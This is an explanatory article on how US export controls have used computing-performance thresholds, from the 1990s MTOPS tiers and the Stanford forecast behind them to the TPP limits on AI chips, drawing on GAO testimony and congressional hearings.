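# Computer export-control performance thresholds, from MTOPS to Total Processing Performance

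## What a performance threshold does in export control

The United States requires companies to get an export license before they ship certain computers and computer chips to certain countries. Since the early 1990s, its regulations have identified many of these products by a measure of computing power. An exporter calculates the figure for its product and compares it with the control threshold, the performance level at or above which a computer or chip needs a license for a given destination. The thresholds of the 1990s used millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The thresholds for artificial intelligence (AI) chips since 2022 use Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department known until 2002 as the Bureau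 of Export Administration, writes and administers the rules.

### How a license works

These rules belong to a larger system for dual-use goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its *"Dual Use" and Other Types of Items Subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorism or weapons-of-mass-destruction applications. A fast computer fits the definition because the same machine can simulate a car crash or a warhead. Goods made specifically as munitions go through a separate State Department system.

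Most exports need no license. Johnson (2000) told the Senate that the Commerce Department handled about 12,000 license applications a year, down from about 100,000 a decade earlier. Johnson gave this testimony, *Export Controls*, for the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress.

Whether a sale needs an export license depends mainly on the item, the destination, the user and the use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* takes exporters through these in order. The exporter first finds the entry on the Commerce Control List whose technical description fits the product (4A003 for computers, for example). Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security. The exporter then checks the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control, where an "X" means that the sale needs a license. Finally, the exporter checks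 the buyer and the purpose. These checks apply even to products below every threshold, so an exporter who knows that a computer will go into a nuclear weapons program needs a license regardless of the computer's performance.

Exporters do this classification themselves, though they may ask BIS for a ruling. An honest mistake does not excuse them from the license requirement.

The same product can therefore be treated differently depending on where it is going and who owns the buyer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined how the October 2023 rules applied to Nvidia's H100, a data center chip for AI. An application to ship H100s to China would probably fail. An application to ship them to a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud would probably succeed, but one for a Saudi subsidiary of China's Alibaba probably would not. Shipments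 to Germany ordinarily needed no license, but shipments to a German subsidiary of China's Tencent did.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application BIS receives. Energy looks mainly at nuclear proliferation, and Defense mainly at national security and regional stability. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats silence as no objection. If the departments disagree, the dispute goes through a series of committees and can end with the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, which excludes several kinds of delay, including some checks on the buyer and negotiations with the applicant over conditions.

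### What the number decides

A performance number can serve three different purposes in export control, so it is imprecise to call a chip above a threshold "banned", as people often do.

A performance threshold can determine whether an exporter needs a license. Under the October 2023 rules, a data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license for export to China. A chip below all of the limits in those rules could be exported there without one, unless the buyer or the use raised a separate problem.

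A threshold can also determine whether a license exception applies. An exception is a standing permission to export a product that would otherwise need a license, provided the sale meets stated conditions. The 1996 computer rules used thresholds this way for a group of countries that included China and Russia. The Bureau of Export Administration testified in late 1997 that civilian buyers in those countries could receive computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS under an exception. Sales to military buyers required an individual license for anything above 2,000 MTOPS.

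A license exception is less useful to an exporter than having no license requirement. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *License Exceptions*, the exporter must certify that the sale meets every condition, and BIS can revoke an exception without notice. The exception for computers also bars the buyer from reselling the machine abroad without fresh authorization. In January 2002 the President announced 190,000 MTOPS as the new level above which computers for China, India and Russia would need a license. But computers above 28,000 MTOPS stayed on the control list, so a 100,000-MTOPS machine was exported under an exception and subject to its conditions. In December 2003 the control list level itself rose to 190,000 MTOPS, a change announced in BIS's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), and machines up to that level no longer needed the exception.

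Finally, a threshold can determine how officials review a license application that the exporter has to file anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this for Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and for comparable chips. Exporters still needed a license to send them to China. BIS had previously reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them unless there was a special reason to approve. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS moved to case-by-case review, which has no such default, if the exporter met a list of conditions. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the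 default.

### Why governments use a number

When exporters classify their own goods, they need a test they can apply before a sale. A theoretical performance figure works because the manufacturer can calculate it from the product's design, without running a test program or knowing how the customer plans to use the product. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), which raised the government's definition of a supercomputer that February, included instructions for the calculation.

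A performance threshold is less convenient when the figure is hard to calculate or check. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) cited the difficulty of calculating MTOPS as one reason for replacing the formula. Others in the supply chain may also be unable to calculate a figure that the designer can. According to CSET, foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, lack the technology to screen incoming design files for TPP and rely mostly on what their customers tell them. In January 2026, BIS required that an independent American laboratory test samples of the H200 and similar chips before shipment.

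Governments care about operations per second only as a proxy for what a buyer could do with a computer. In the 1990s the classic worries were nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, but there were other military uses. Johnson cited studies for the Commerce and Defense Departments that tied designing the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft, to speeds of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and simulating how sound travels through submarines and water to 21,000 MTOPS. Since 2022 the main concern has been training advanced AI models, which BIS expects to have uses in autonomous weapons, targeting and cyberattacks.

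How well the number represents these uses was already disputed in the 1990s. The Bureau of Export Administration told Congress in 1997 that speed made little difference to weapons design below 7,000 MTOPS, and that American designers had produced some of the country's most sophisticated weapons on computers rated far below 2,000 MTOPS. A threshold low enough to cover such work would also have covered personal computers sold in corner stores. The bureau saw this as a reason to control less. Johnson instead argued that the executive branch had never clearly stated which military uses it meant to protect at each performance level, and that until it did, nobody could say what the threshold should be or whether MTOPS was the right measure. He added that a fast computer is of little use for complex problems without the right application software.

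These positions are more compatible than they look. Both imply that computing power is one of several inputs to a weapons program, and that a buyer with skilled people may need less of it than regulators assumed when they set the threshold. This weakens the case for any exact figure, but less so for uses that need large amounts of computing power. Training large AI models fits that description much better than most weapons work of the 1990s did.

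### Fixed numbers and doubling hardware

A harder problem is that hardware keeps improving while a rule is in force. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, an industry trend known as Moore's law. People in the export control debate used a looser version, which the Bureau of Export Administration gave in 1997 as a doubling of a microprocessor's capabilities every eighteen months.

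A hypothetical rule sets a threshold of 1,000 units. On the day it takes effect, an ordinary office computer performs at 250 units and the fastest machine on sale at 4,000. Both figures then double every two years.

| Years after the rule | Ordinary computer | Threshold | Fastest machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 |

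After four years, the ordinary office computer needs a license. In general, if the threshold is L, the ordinary computer starts at P, and performance doubles every T years, the ordinary computer reaches the threshold after T × log₂(L/P) years. Here L/P is 4, so performance must double twice, which takes four years if it doubles every two years and three if it doubles every eighteen months. Because the time depends on the logarithm of the threshold, even a tenfold increase in the threshold adds only about 3.3 doublings, or a little under seven years at the two-year rate.

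As the last column of the table shows, a restricted buyer who may purchase anything just under 1,000 units starts with a quarter of the power of the fastest machine, but is held to a sixteenth four years later. An unchanged threshold therefore becomes stricter in two ways. It catches more ordinary goods, and it leaves the restricted country further behind unless that country can build comparable machines or buy them elsewhere. To keep a rival a fixed distance behind, officials have to raise the threshold on a schedule. They can let the gap grow by leaving the threshold unchanged, but only until the volume of ordinary goods or the supply from other countries makes the limit unenforceable.

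Whoever sets the threshold is forecasting what will be on the market, and who will be selling it, before the next revision. The government sometimes states and defends that forecast, but often leaves it implicit.

The 1994 rule is an early example of the implied kind. It raised the supercomputer threshold from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS, almost eightfold. If performance doubled every eighteen months, an increase of that size should have lasted more than four years, but the government replaced the 1,500 figure in January 1996, after less than two. This was probably partly because 195 was badly out of date by 1994, so much of the increase only made up for earlier gains in performance. American negotiators seem to have expected the new threshold to be short-lived, since the notice announcing it said they were still seeking agreement on 2,000 MTOPS.

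By late 1997, that higher figure was also becoming outdated. Single chips ran at 1,300 MTOPS, and the industry planned to sell one that reached 2,000 the following year, roughly the increase expected if performance doubles every eighteen months. The bureau's witness thought the 2,000 MTOPS level might cover video games within a year or two.

### Agreement with other countries

A threshold in one country does little if another country sells the same machine. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their lists through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), in which any member could block a listed export to the Soviet bloc. CoCom closed in March 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded it in 1996, is weaker because each member makes its own licensing decisions. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) described it as a voluntary forum, then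 of 33 countries, for agreeing which dual-use goods deserve special scrutiny and reporting. Wassenaar members settled on a new list in December 2002, but the United States did not put the computer changes into its own rules until a year later. Earlier, in January 2002, the United States had raised its threshold without the other members' consensus, and State Department officials told GAO that this might make later agreements harder to reach. The AI chip limits since 2022 are American rules and did not come from the Wassenaar list.

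### The thresholds in order

Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) is the formula for a computer's MTOPS rating. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which replaced it in 2006, counts only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more. Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and performance density is TPP divided by the area of silicon that counts under the rule. Aggregate TPP is the sum of many chips' TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its use in the newest rule, which applies to data centers that supply computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

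| Year | Measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | CTP | 2,000, 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS |
| 1999–2002 | CTP | 12,300, rising to 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | APP | 0.75 weighted teraflops |
| 2022 | TPP and interconnect bandwidth | 4,800 and 600 gigabytes per second |
| 2023 | TPP and performance density | 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 |
| January 2026 | TPP and memory bandwidth | 21,000 and 6,500 gigabytes per second |
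| November 2026 | Aggregate TPP | 12,000,000 |

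## The 1996 rule and the forecast behind it

In January 1996 the Commerce Department replaced its single supercomputer threshold of 1,500 MTOPS with several thresholds that depended on the destination and the buyer. Much of the reasoning came from a forecast in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart for the Commerce and Defense Departments. The study estimated how powerful a computer had to be before the United States could realistically keep track of it, and how fast that level was rising.

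### How a computer got its MTOPS rating

Exporters calculated MTOPS with the Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) formula, which the members of CoCom adopted in June 1990, according to Goodman and colleagues. A technical note in the export regulations gives the steps. The exporter takes each unit of the processor that does arithmetic and finds R, the number of operations it can complete in a second, in millions. Floating-point operations, which scientific programs mostly use, count in full. Whole-number additions count for a third. The exporter then multiplies R by a factor L, which depends on the word length (WL), the number of bits in each number the unit works on:

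L = 1/3 + WL/96

L is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers. The product of R and L is the unit's theoretical performance (TP). If several units can work at the same time, the exporter ranks them from the fastest down and adds them together, with a discount on every unit after the first:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + …

Each C is 0.75 for units that share a memory. For processors with separate memories, C starts at 0.75 and falls in steps to 0.30 for units beyond the 256th. Slow links between the processors reduce it further.

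One example is a personal computer with Intel's 350-megahertz Pentium II chip, a current model in 1998. The chip completes one 64-bit floating-point operation per clock cycle, which gives 350 × 1 = 350. In the same cycle it can complete a 32-bit whole-number addition, which gives 350/3 × 2/3 = 77.78. The rating is therefore 350 + 0.75 × 77.78 = 408.33 MTOPS, the figure Johnson gave for this chip in a 1998 GAO report.

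A second Pentium II sharing the same memory would add 0.75 × (350 + 77.78), or about 321 MTOPS. A machine with six of these processors would rate just over 2,000 MTOPS, slightly above the lowest of the 1996 thresholds. Supercomputer ratings rose with added processors in much the same way. Goodman and colleagues list the Cray C90 at 1,437 MTOPS with one processor and 21,125 with sixteen, or about 1,313 for each processor added. A buyer could therefore raise a computer's rating after delivery by adding processors, a possibility that became central to the 1995 forecast.

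### From a list of machines to 1,500 MTOPS

The United States had controlled fast computers for decades before it used MTOPS. In 1984 it agreed to control them jointly with Japan, its main competitor in supercomputers, and for seven years the two governments worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary. In 1988 Congress told the Commerce Department to publish a definition. The department proposed a threshold of 160 million floating-point operations per second, the peak speed of the Cray-1, and in 1990 it proposed three levels instead. Neither proposal became final. Goodman and colleagues report that the United States and Japan settled on 195 MTOPS in June 1991.

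That number was soon outdated. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and favored some form of indexing, though it did not represent the views of the report's main panel. By early 1993, companies were selling workstations (powerful desktop computers for engineers) that counted as supercomputers under the threshold. When President Clinton visited one of these companies, Silicon Graphics, an employee challenged him to lift the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it.

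The administration proposed a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS that September. It needed Japan's agreement, and in December its negotiators agreed on 1,500 with Japan, which took effect in February 1994. A year later the administration was reviewing the threshold again. An interagency group under the National Security Council wanted a study in time for the next talks with Japan, which gave Goodman and colleagues about three months.

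### A threshold between two bounds

Goodman and colleagues began with three conditions that must hold for controlling computers to make sense. There must be important military problems that people cannot solve well without a powerful computer. Some country of concern must have the scientific and military skills to work on those problems. And the computers must have features that allow governments to control them. Governments have no reason to adopt the policy if either of the first two conditions fails, and no way to carry it out if the third fails.

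They derived a range for the threshold from these conditions. The lower bound is the most powerful computer that a country of concern could build, or buy despite the controls. A threshold below that level costs exporters money and does little to stop a determined buyer. The upper bound is the computing power needed for the least demanding of the important military uses that lie above the lower bound. A higher threshold would release machines capable of that use. If the lower bound rises above what every important use needs, no workable threshold is left.

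The two bounds rested on different kinds of evidence. For the upper bound, the researchers had Defense Department databases covering about 700 applications, but most entries recorded the computers people used or hoped to get. The test required knowing the least powerful computer that could still do the job. Only interviews could establish that, and the researchers had time to cover only a small fraction of the projects. Engineers also found the question odd, and the researchers warned that the answers might be rather subjective.

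Within the range, officials could set the threshold just above the lower bound, on the principle of controlling whatever can be controlled. They could also set it higher, just below the first group of military uses, which would free some sales from control with little loss of security. The study described how one might weigh the commercial gain against the security loss but did not try to do so.

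### What made a computer uncontrollable

In the 1990s debate, an "uncontrollable" computer was one so widely sold that tracking it cost more than officials and industry would pay. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that this was a matter of degree and that people would disagree about what cost was tolerable. They named six factors:

- Size. A desktop or rack-mounted machine is easy to move and needs no special room, power supply or liquid cooling.
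- Age. Owners replace and resell computers after a few years, and the manufacturer loses sight of them. One maker of high-end machines said that customers removed half of its systems within four years.
- Scalability, meaning how far and how easily a user can add processors. Manufacturers relied on their service engineers to notice what customers were doing, so an upgrade that needed no engineer could go unseen.
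- The number of units in use. Companies' estimates of the point at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 machines to several thousand.
- The sales channel. A company that sells through dealers may never learn who the final customer is.
- The price of the smallest version. Below about half a million dollars, many universities and corporate departments could buy a machine from their own budgets, which made for a much larger market.

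Multiprocessor workstations and servers, chiefly the Silicon Graphics Challenge series and the Cray CS6400, set the lower bound in 1995. Silicon Graphics sold one such model with two processors for $128,000 and with eighteen for $1.2 million, and a customer could upgrade from two to eighteen without help. Cray users could add processors while the machine was running. Both manufacturers were confident that they knew where nearly every unit was, but they could not know how many processors a unit now contained. The argument for calling these computers uncontrollable therefore depended more on upgrades than on smuggling.

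The researchers also looked at what Russia, China and India could build for themselves. India had received a Cray in 1986 for its weather bureau, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Partly out of frustration with such conditions, Indian institutes began building their own parallel computers from commercial Western chips, and by 1992 they had a 64-processor machine that they could export. But workstation makers were now combining processors too, and using better chips. By 1995, American machines that anyone could buy had overtaken most, if not all, of these national projects, so the American market determined the lower bound.

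Clustering, which links many ordinary computers into a single, more powerful machine, could have raised the bound. The researchers left it out of the calculation because the links were then too slow for many military problems.

### The forecast

Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after its first shipment, once many customers own it and a secondhand market exists. On that assumption, they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. Government officials later shortened this forecast to the statement that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by 1997.

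| Date | Most powerful uncontrollable computer (MTOPS) | Next group of military uses above it (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 7,000–8,000 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 7,000–8,000 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | 10,000–15,000 |
| Before 2000 | over 16,000 | no group, only individual uses |

The group at 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS included developing acoustic sensors and processing some radar images. The next group included military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear blasts. Above 20,000 MTOPS there were isolated cases, such as a planned sonar array that needed at least 120,000 MTOPS to process its signals as they arrived.

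The researchers could base the 1997 figure largely on the ratings of existing machines. They assumed that a machine became uncontrollable two years after it came onto the market, so the machines that would reach that point in 1997 were already coming out in 1995. The two-year lag was more doubtful. They noted that workstation makers often made 70 to 90 percent of a model's lifetime sales in its first two years, so some machines might become uncontrollable after only one year.

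On these numbers, 7,000 MTOPS was a reasonable threshold for 1996. It was well above the lower bound, and the study found very few military uses that a threshold of 4,000 would protect but one of 7,000 would not. However, it would be out of date within about a year. By 2000 the rising lower bound would have passed both groups of uses, leaving little for a threshold to protect unless new uses appeared. The study therefore recommended repeating the analysis at least every twelve months. The next increase in the threshold came in 1999.

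They also concluded that nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, the traditional reasons for controlling computers, could no longer justify the policy, because nearly all the basic work in both fields was possible on computers whose export could not be controlled. Powerful computers could still help a country develop second-generation nuclear weapons. They thought the better case for controls was now military operations, where a computer has to process sensor data immediately and fit inside an aircraft or a ship.

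### The four tiers

President Clinton announced the new policy in October 1995, and the rule followed in January. It sorted countries into four computer tiers. The table is based on Johnson's summary of the rule.

| Tier | Countries | Allowed without an individual license | Individual license required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Any level | None |
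| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, Poland and South Africa | Up to 10,000 MTOPS | Above 10,000 |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Up to 2,000, or 7,000 for civilian buyers | Above 2,000 for military or weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for everyone |
| 4 | Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria | Almost nothing | Almost everything, with a presumption of denial |

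In tier 4, Sudan and Syria could receive computers below 6 MTOPS without a license, but the other five countries needed a license for any computer.

Officials assigned each country to a tier based on its weapons programs, its membership in nonproliferation agreements, the quality of its export controls, its relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions, and its licensing history. The thresholds of 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS match the levels at which the Stanford study found its two groups of military uses. The 2,000 MTOPS threshold for military buyers has no such basis in the study and was less than half the level the researchers already considered uncontrollable.

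William Reinsch, who headed the Bureau of Export Administration, explained the plan's origin at a September 1998 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). He said several agencies had made proposals and the President adopted the Defense Department's. As Reinsch understood it, the department wanted computer manufacturers to export because their export earnings paid for research on the next generation of machines. The military increasingly depended on commercial computers, he said, but accounted for less than 10 percent of the manufacturers' business.

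This argument is separate from the one about controllability, because it would support higher thresholds even for computers that the government could track. It also makes it harder to tell how much the 1996 decision depended on the forecast.

The rule also made exporters responsible for deciding whether a buyer was civilian, which determined whether a 5,000-MTOPS computer going to China needed a license. Some officials and industry representatives told GAO that companies lacked the information to decide this, particularly for buyers in China.

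### Licenses and exports after the change

The Commerce Department approved 395 licenses for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in fiscal year 1997, according to Johnson. Applications fell from 459 to 125, while denials rose from one to six. Applicants withdrew the remaining applications.

Recorded exports of these machines rose from 301 in fiscal 1995 to 3,330 in fiscal 1997. The figures are not fully comparable because the earlier one counts computers above 1,500 MTOPS and the later one starts at 2,000. Johnson cautioned that the new rule might not explain all of the change.

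Most of the fall in licenses probably came from exports to the countries that became tier 1, for which the new rule ended licensing altogether. Those countries received 231 of the 301 machines in the 1995 figure, while the countries that became tier 3, including China and Russia, received only 25. From January 1996 to September 1997, American companies exported 3,967 high-performance computers, of which 72 percent went to tier 1 and 5.5 percent, or 220 machines, went to tier 3. China bought 77 of those 220, Israel 48, Russia 28 and India 19.

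The sales that caused the political trouble were a small part of this total. Sellers illegally sent 17 American computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Reinsch told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that this was an outright violation of clear rules. He seems right about the threshold, because a weapons laboratory is not a civilian buyer and the 7,000 level did not apply to it.

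The case does more to weaken the argument for setting different thresholds for different buyers. Before 1996, an exporter needed a license to send Russia any computer above 1,500 MTOPS, so an official would see the application. Afterward, a company that misjudged its customer, or chose not to look closely, could ship a much more powerful machine without the government knowing. Congress partly closed this gap in a defense act for fiscal year 1998 by requiring companies to give advance notice of such sales.

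Less is known about China. All 77 machines went there without individual licenses, which means the exporters had classed the buyers as civilian and the machines as below 7,000 MTOPS. Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the hearing, said China's nuclear weapons complex had obtained American supercomputers. Johnson did not investigate how the buyers used the machines. China had not let American officials inspect computers after delivery, though it reportedly agreed to do so in June 1998. Even when officials could inspect a computer, they normally confirmed only that it was still there.

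### Was the forecast right?

Johnson criticized the Stanford study for having no empirical evidence that any group of computers was uncontrollable. The study gave vague cutoffs for its six factors, most plainly the range of 200 to several thousand units. It said the cost of tracking had become intolerable but did not estimate it. Cochran asked whether, under the study's definition, computers could become uncontrollable just because nobody was willing to pay for controls. Johnson agreed that the definition could be read that way.

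The study's authors disagreed, at least in part. GAO staff told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the authors thought they had enough information for a theoretical approach like theirs. They were less sure of their definition of "uncontrollable", and they admitted that their finding for the 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS range did not fully meet it. Reinsch added that the authors had received a lot of confidential sales data from companies and could not publish it.

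His own defense was that the study was a prediction and that the 1998 market showed it had come true. By his figures, companies had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000, and some hundreds above 10,000.

GAO's export data allow a rough check. They cover the 21 months from January 1996 to September 1997.

| Rating (MTOPS) | Computers exported |
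|---|---|
| 2,000–2,999 | 2,310 |
| 3,000–4,999 | 1,060 |
| 5,000–6,999 | 268 |
| 7,000–9,999 | 157 |
| 10,000 and above | 172 |

The study's claim about 1995 looks plausible, since machines approaching 5,000 MTOPS were selling abroad in large numbers soon afterward. Its claim about 1997 is weaker, because exports between 5,000 and 10,000 MTOPS came to 425 machines, near the bottom of the range in which companies said that tracking becomes difficult. Computers of that power were on the market, as the study predicted, but Reinsch's figures don't show whether the government could still keep track of them.

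Using the number of later sales as proof that controls would have failed is also somewhat circular, because the 1996 rule allowed many of those sales. The problem is smaller for sales to allies, which would probably have been licensed anyway.

Johnson asked the agencies whether countries of concern had upgraded American computers past the limits, and they had no examples. But embassy officials had inspected delivered computers only 20 times in three years, and special teams from Washington made 19 more visits in 1997. There were so few checks that the lack of examples is weak evidence about whether such upgrades happened.

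Control also depended on how the government wrote the rule. Officials rated each computer as it left the factory, which is why upgrades were such a problem. They could instead have rated it at the highest performance it could reach, or required manufacturers to modify machines for tier 3 so that nobody could add processors. Three years after the first study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer returned to the same questions in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). According to Johnson, they accepted that rating machines at their highest attainable performance would remove the worry about secret upgrades. If so, part of what the first study had described as a fact about the market resulted from the licensing procedure.

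The two sides also disagreed about foreign supply. Johnson found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated sales abroad, with limited competition from Japan and Germany, whose governments had similar controls. China's own machines reached perhaps 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000. He concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

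Reinsch thought this was correct but addressed the wrong question. In his view, China needed only four or five machines, or perhaps ten, for much of its weapons work, not an industry that could compete with IBM. His staff had searched the internet and found dealers in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering computers above 2,000 MTOPS.

Commerce had the better argument on this point. American dominance of the market gave the US government control over the first sale of a machine, but much less control over its resale. Most of the exported machines were in tier 1 countries, which received them without individual licenses, and officials in Germany and Britain told GAO that they did not enforce American limits on resale.

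### The missing threat assessment

The government had also asked the Stanford researchers to assess how countries of concern could use powerful computers for military purposes, but they covered American uses instead. Johnson told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the study's most important limitation was that it made no finding on these risks. The lead author told GAO that the government did not collect the necessary data systematically, and the study recommended that the government start doing so. According to Johnson, the executive branch then changed the rule without assessing the risks itself. The Defense Department replied that it had considered them, but it gave GAO no documents showing how.

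Reinsch told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the administration had first asked what it could control and then considered national security. He saw little point in starting with national security, because even an office PC could help a weapons designer and nobody could stop the sale of PCs. Johnson wanted the government to establish the security reason for controls first.

The Stanford study's definition supports Johnson on this point. Goodman and colleagues had written that the tolerable cost of control depends in part on the perceived risk of a sale. An official who expects serious harm will pay to track more machines, which raises the performance level at which computers become uncontrollable. The lower bound therefore needed a threat assessment as much as the upper one did.

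The first such assessment came in June 1998, nearly two and a half years after the rule, when the Energy Department completed a study for a House committee. It covered only nuclear weapons. As Johnson summarizes it, the value of a powerful computer depends on how complex the weapon is and, even more, on whether the country has good nuclear test data to check its simulations against. The department expected the greatest effect in China, especially under a test ban. Russia would gain less because it had so much test experience, and its gain would mainly be confidence that its existing weapons still worked. A country making its first simple weapons needed only personal computers.

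India and Pakistan had just changed position on this scale by testing nuclear devices in May 1998, and the department thought that the new data might let them make better use of computers between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Civilian buyers in India could already get machines in most of that range without a license. An earlier assessment might have persuaded officials to spend more on tracking these machines. It is less clear that it would have produced a lower threshold, because the Stanford study had called the machines uncontrollable in 1995. Johnson reported in September 1998 that the executive branch still had not worked out which countries could use such computers for conventional weapons and other non-nuclear purposes, or at what performance levels.

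That left the 2,000 MTOPS threshold for military buyers in tier 3. Johnson told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that officials had described it as a conservative choice made between agencies, with no minutes or other documents to explain it. It may have carried over from the administration's 1993 proposal, which used the same figure. A low threshold can still prompt a closer look at a sale, even if it cannot keep the machine out of a country, but the officials do not seem to have defended it that way. At the hearing, Reinsch showed the senators a new IBM chip, smaller than a fingernail, that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS by itself. IBM planned to start using it in products in late 1999 or early 2000.

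## The threshold increases of 1999 to 2002

The 1996 thresholds for tier 3, the group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel, lasted three and a half years. Starting in August 1999, the government raised them five times in less than three years, taking the limit for civilian buyers from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. It based most of the increases on forecasts of what computer makers would be selling within about six months. Meanwhile, Congress had made increases slower and, at least formally, harder to justify.

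### What Congress required

The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 became law in November 1997. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* gives its computer provisions as Congress later amended them. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The exporter needed a license only if any of the five agencies objected in writing within ten days.

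The procedure took effect in February 1998. According to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Implements National Defense Authorization Act Provisions on High Performance Computers* (1998), it covered machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, which exporters had previously shipped to civilian buyers without notifying the government.

Commerce also had to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after its delivery to a tier 3 country and explain to Congress each year why it had missed any. To help with these checks, exporters had to report within 30 days who had received each computer.

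The President could raise the 2,000 figure, but he had to send four congressional committees a report that covered three subjects:

- how far computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries
- all potential military uses of computers at the new level
- the effect of those uses on American national security

The new threshold took effect 180 days after the report. Congress also barred the President from removing from tier 3 any nuclear power outside NATO and certain countries that had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This covered China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, so raising the threshold was the main way left to relax the controls on them.

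According to GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999), the government approved 4,092 high-performance computers for tier 3 between November 1997 and August 1999, including 1,924 for China. In the 21 months covered by the earlier export data, tier 3 had received 220 machines, including 77 for China. The comparison is rough, because the later figure includes processors for upgrades and some approved machines may never have shipped, but growth this large suggests that the 2,000 MTOPS threshold now covered fairly ordinary products. Only 141 of the 4,092 were machines below 7,000 MTOPS that required a license, which indicated a possible military or weapons-related buyer. India accounted for 79 of those.

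### License levels and notification levels

After the act, tier 3 had two kinds of threshold. An exporter needed an individual license for computers above the license level, and had to give notice and wait ten days for those above the notification level. The license level differed for civilian and military buyers until October 2000.

The table gives each increase in MTOPS, with the date it took effect in brackets.

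| Announced | License level, civilian buyers | License level, military buyers | Notification level |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 1999 | 12,300 (August 3, 1999) | 6,500 (January 23, 2000) | 6,500 (January 23, 2000) |
| February 1, 2000 | 20,000 (March 10, 2000) | 12,500 (August 14, 2000) | 12,500 (August 14, 2000) |
| August 3, 2000 | 28,000 (October 13, 2000) | 28,000 (October 13, 2000) | 28,000 (February 26, 2001) |
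| January 10, 2001 | 85,000 (January 19, 2001) | 85,000 (January 19, 2001) | 85,000 (March 20, 2001) |
| January 2, 2002 | 190,000 (March 3, 2002) | 190,000 (March 3, 2002) | Same as the license level |

Buyers working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles still needed a license throughout, as did some military buyers.

The 180-day wait applied by law only to the notification level. The administration could raise the license level for civilian buyers as soon as it published a rule. For military buyers, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) tied the license level to the notification level, so increases to both had to wait 180 days. This seems to have been the bureau's own choice, because in October 2000 it raised the military license level without waiting.

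### Why 180 days mattered

In July 1999 the administration promised to review the levels every six months, about as long as the wait before a new notification level could take effect. As a result, each new level was nearly out of date by the time it applied. The 6,500 MTOPS level took effect nine days before the President announced the next increase, to 12,500, which itself took effect eleven days after he announced a further increase.

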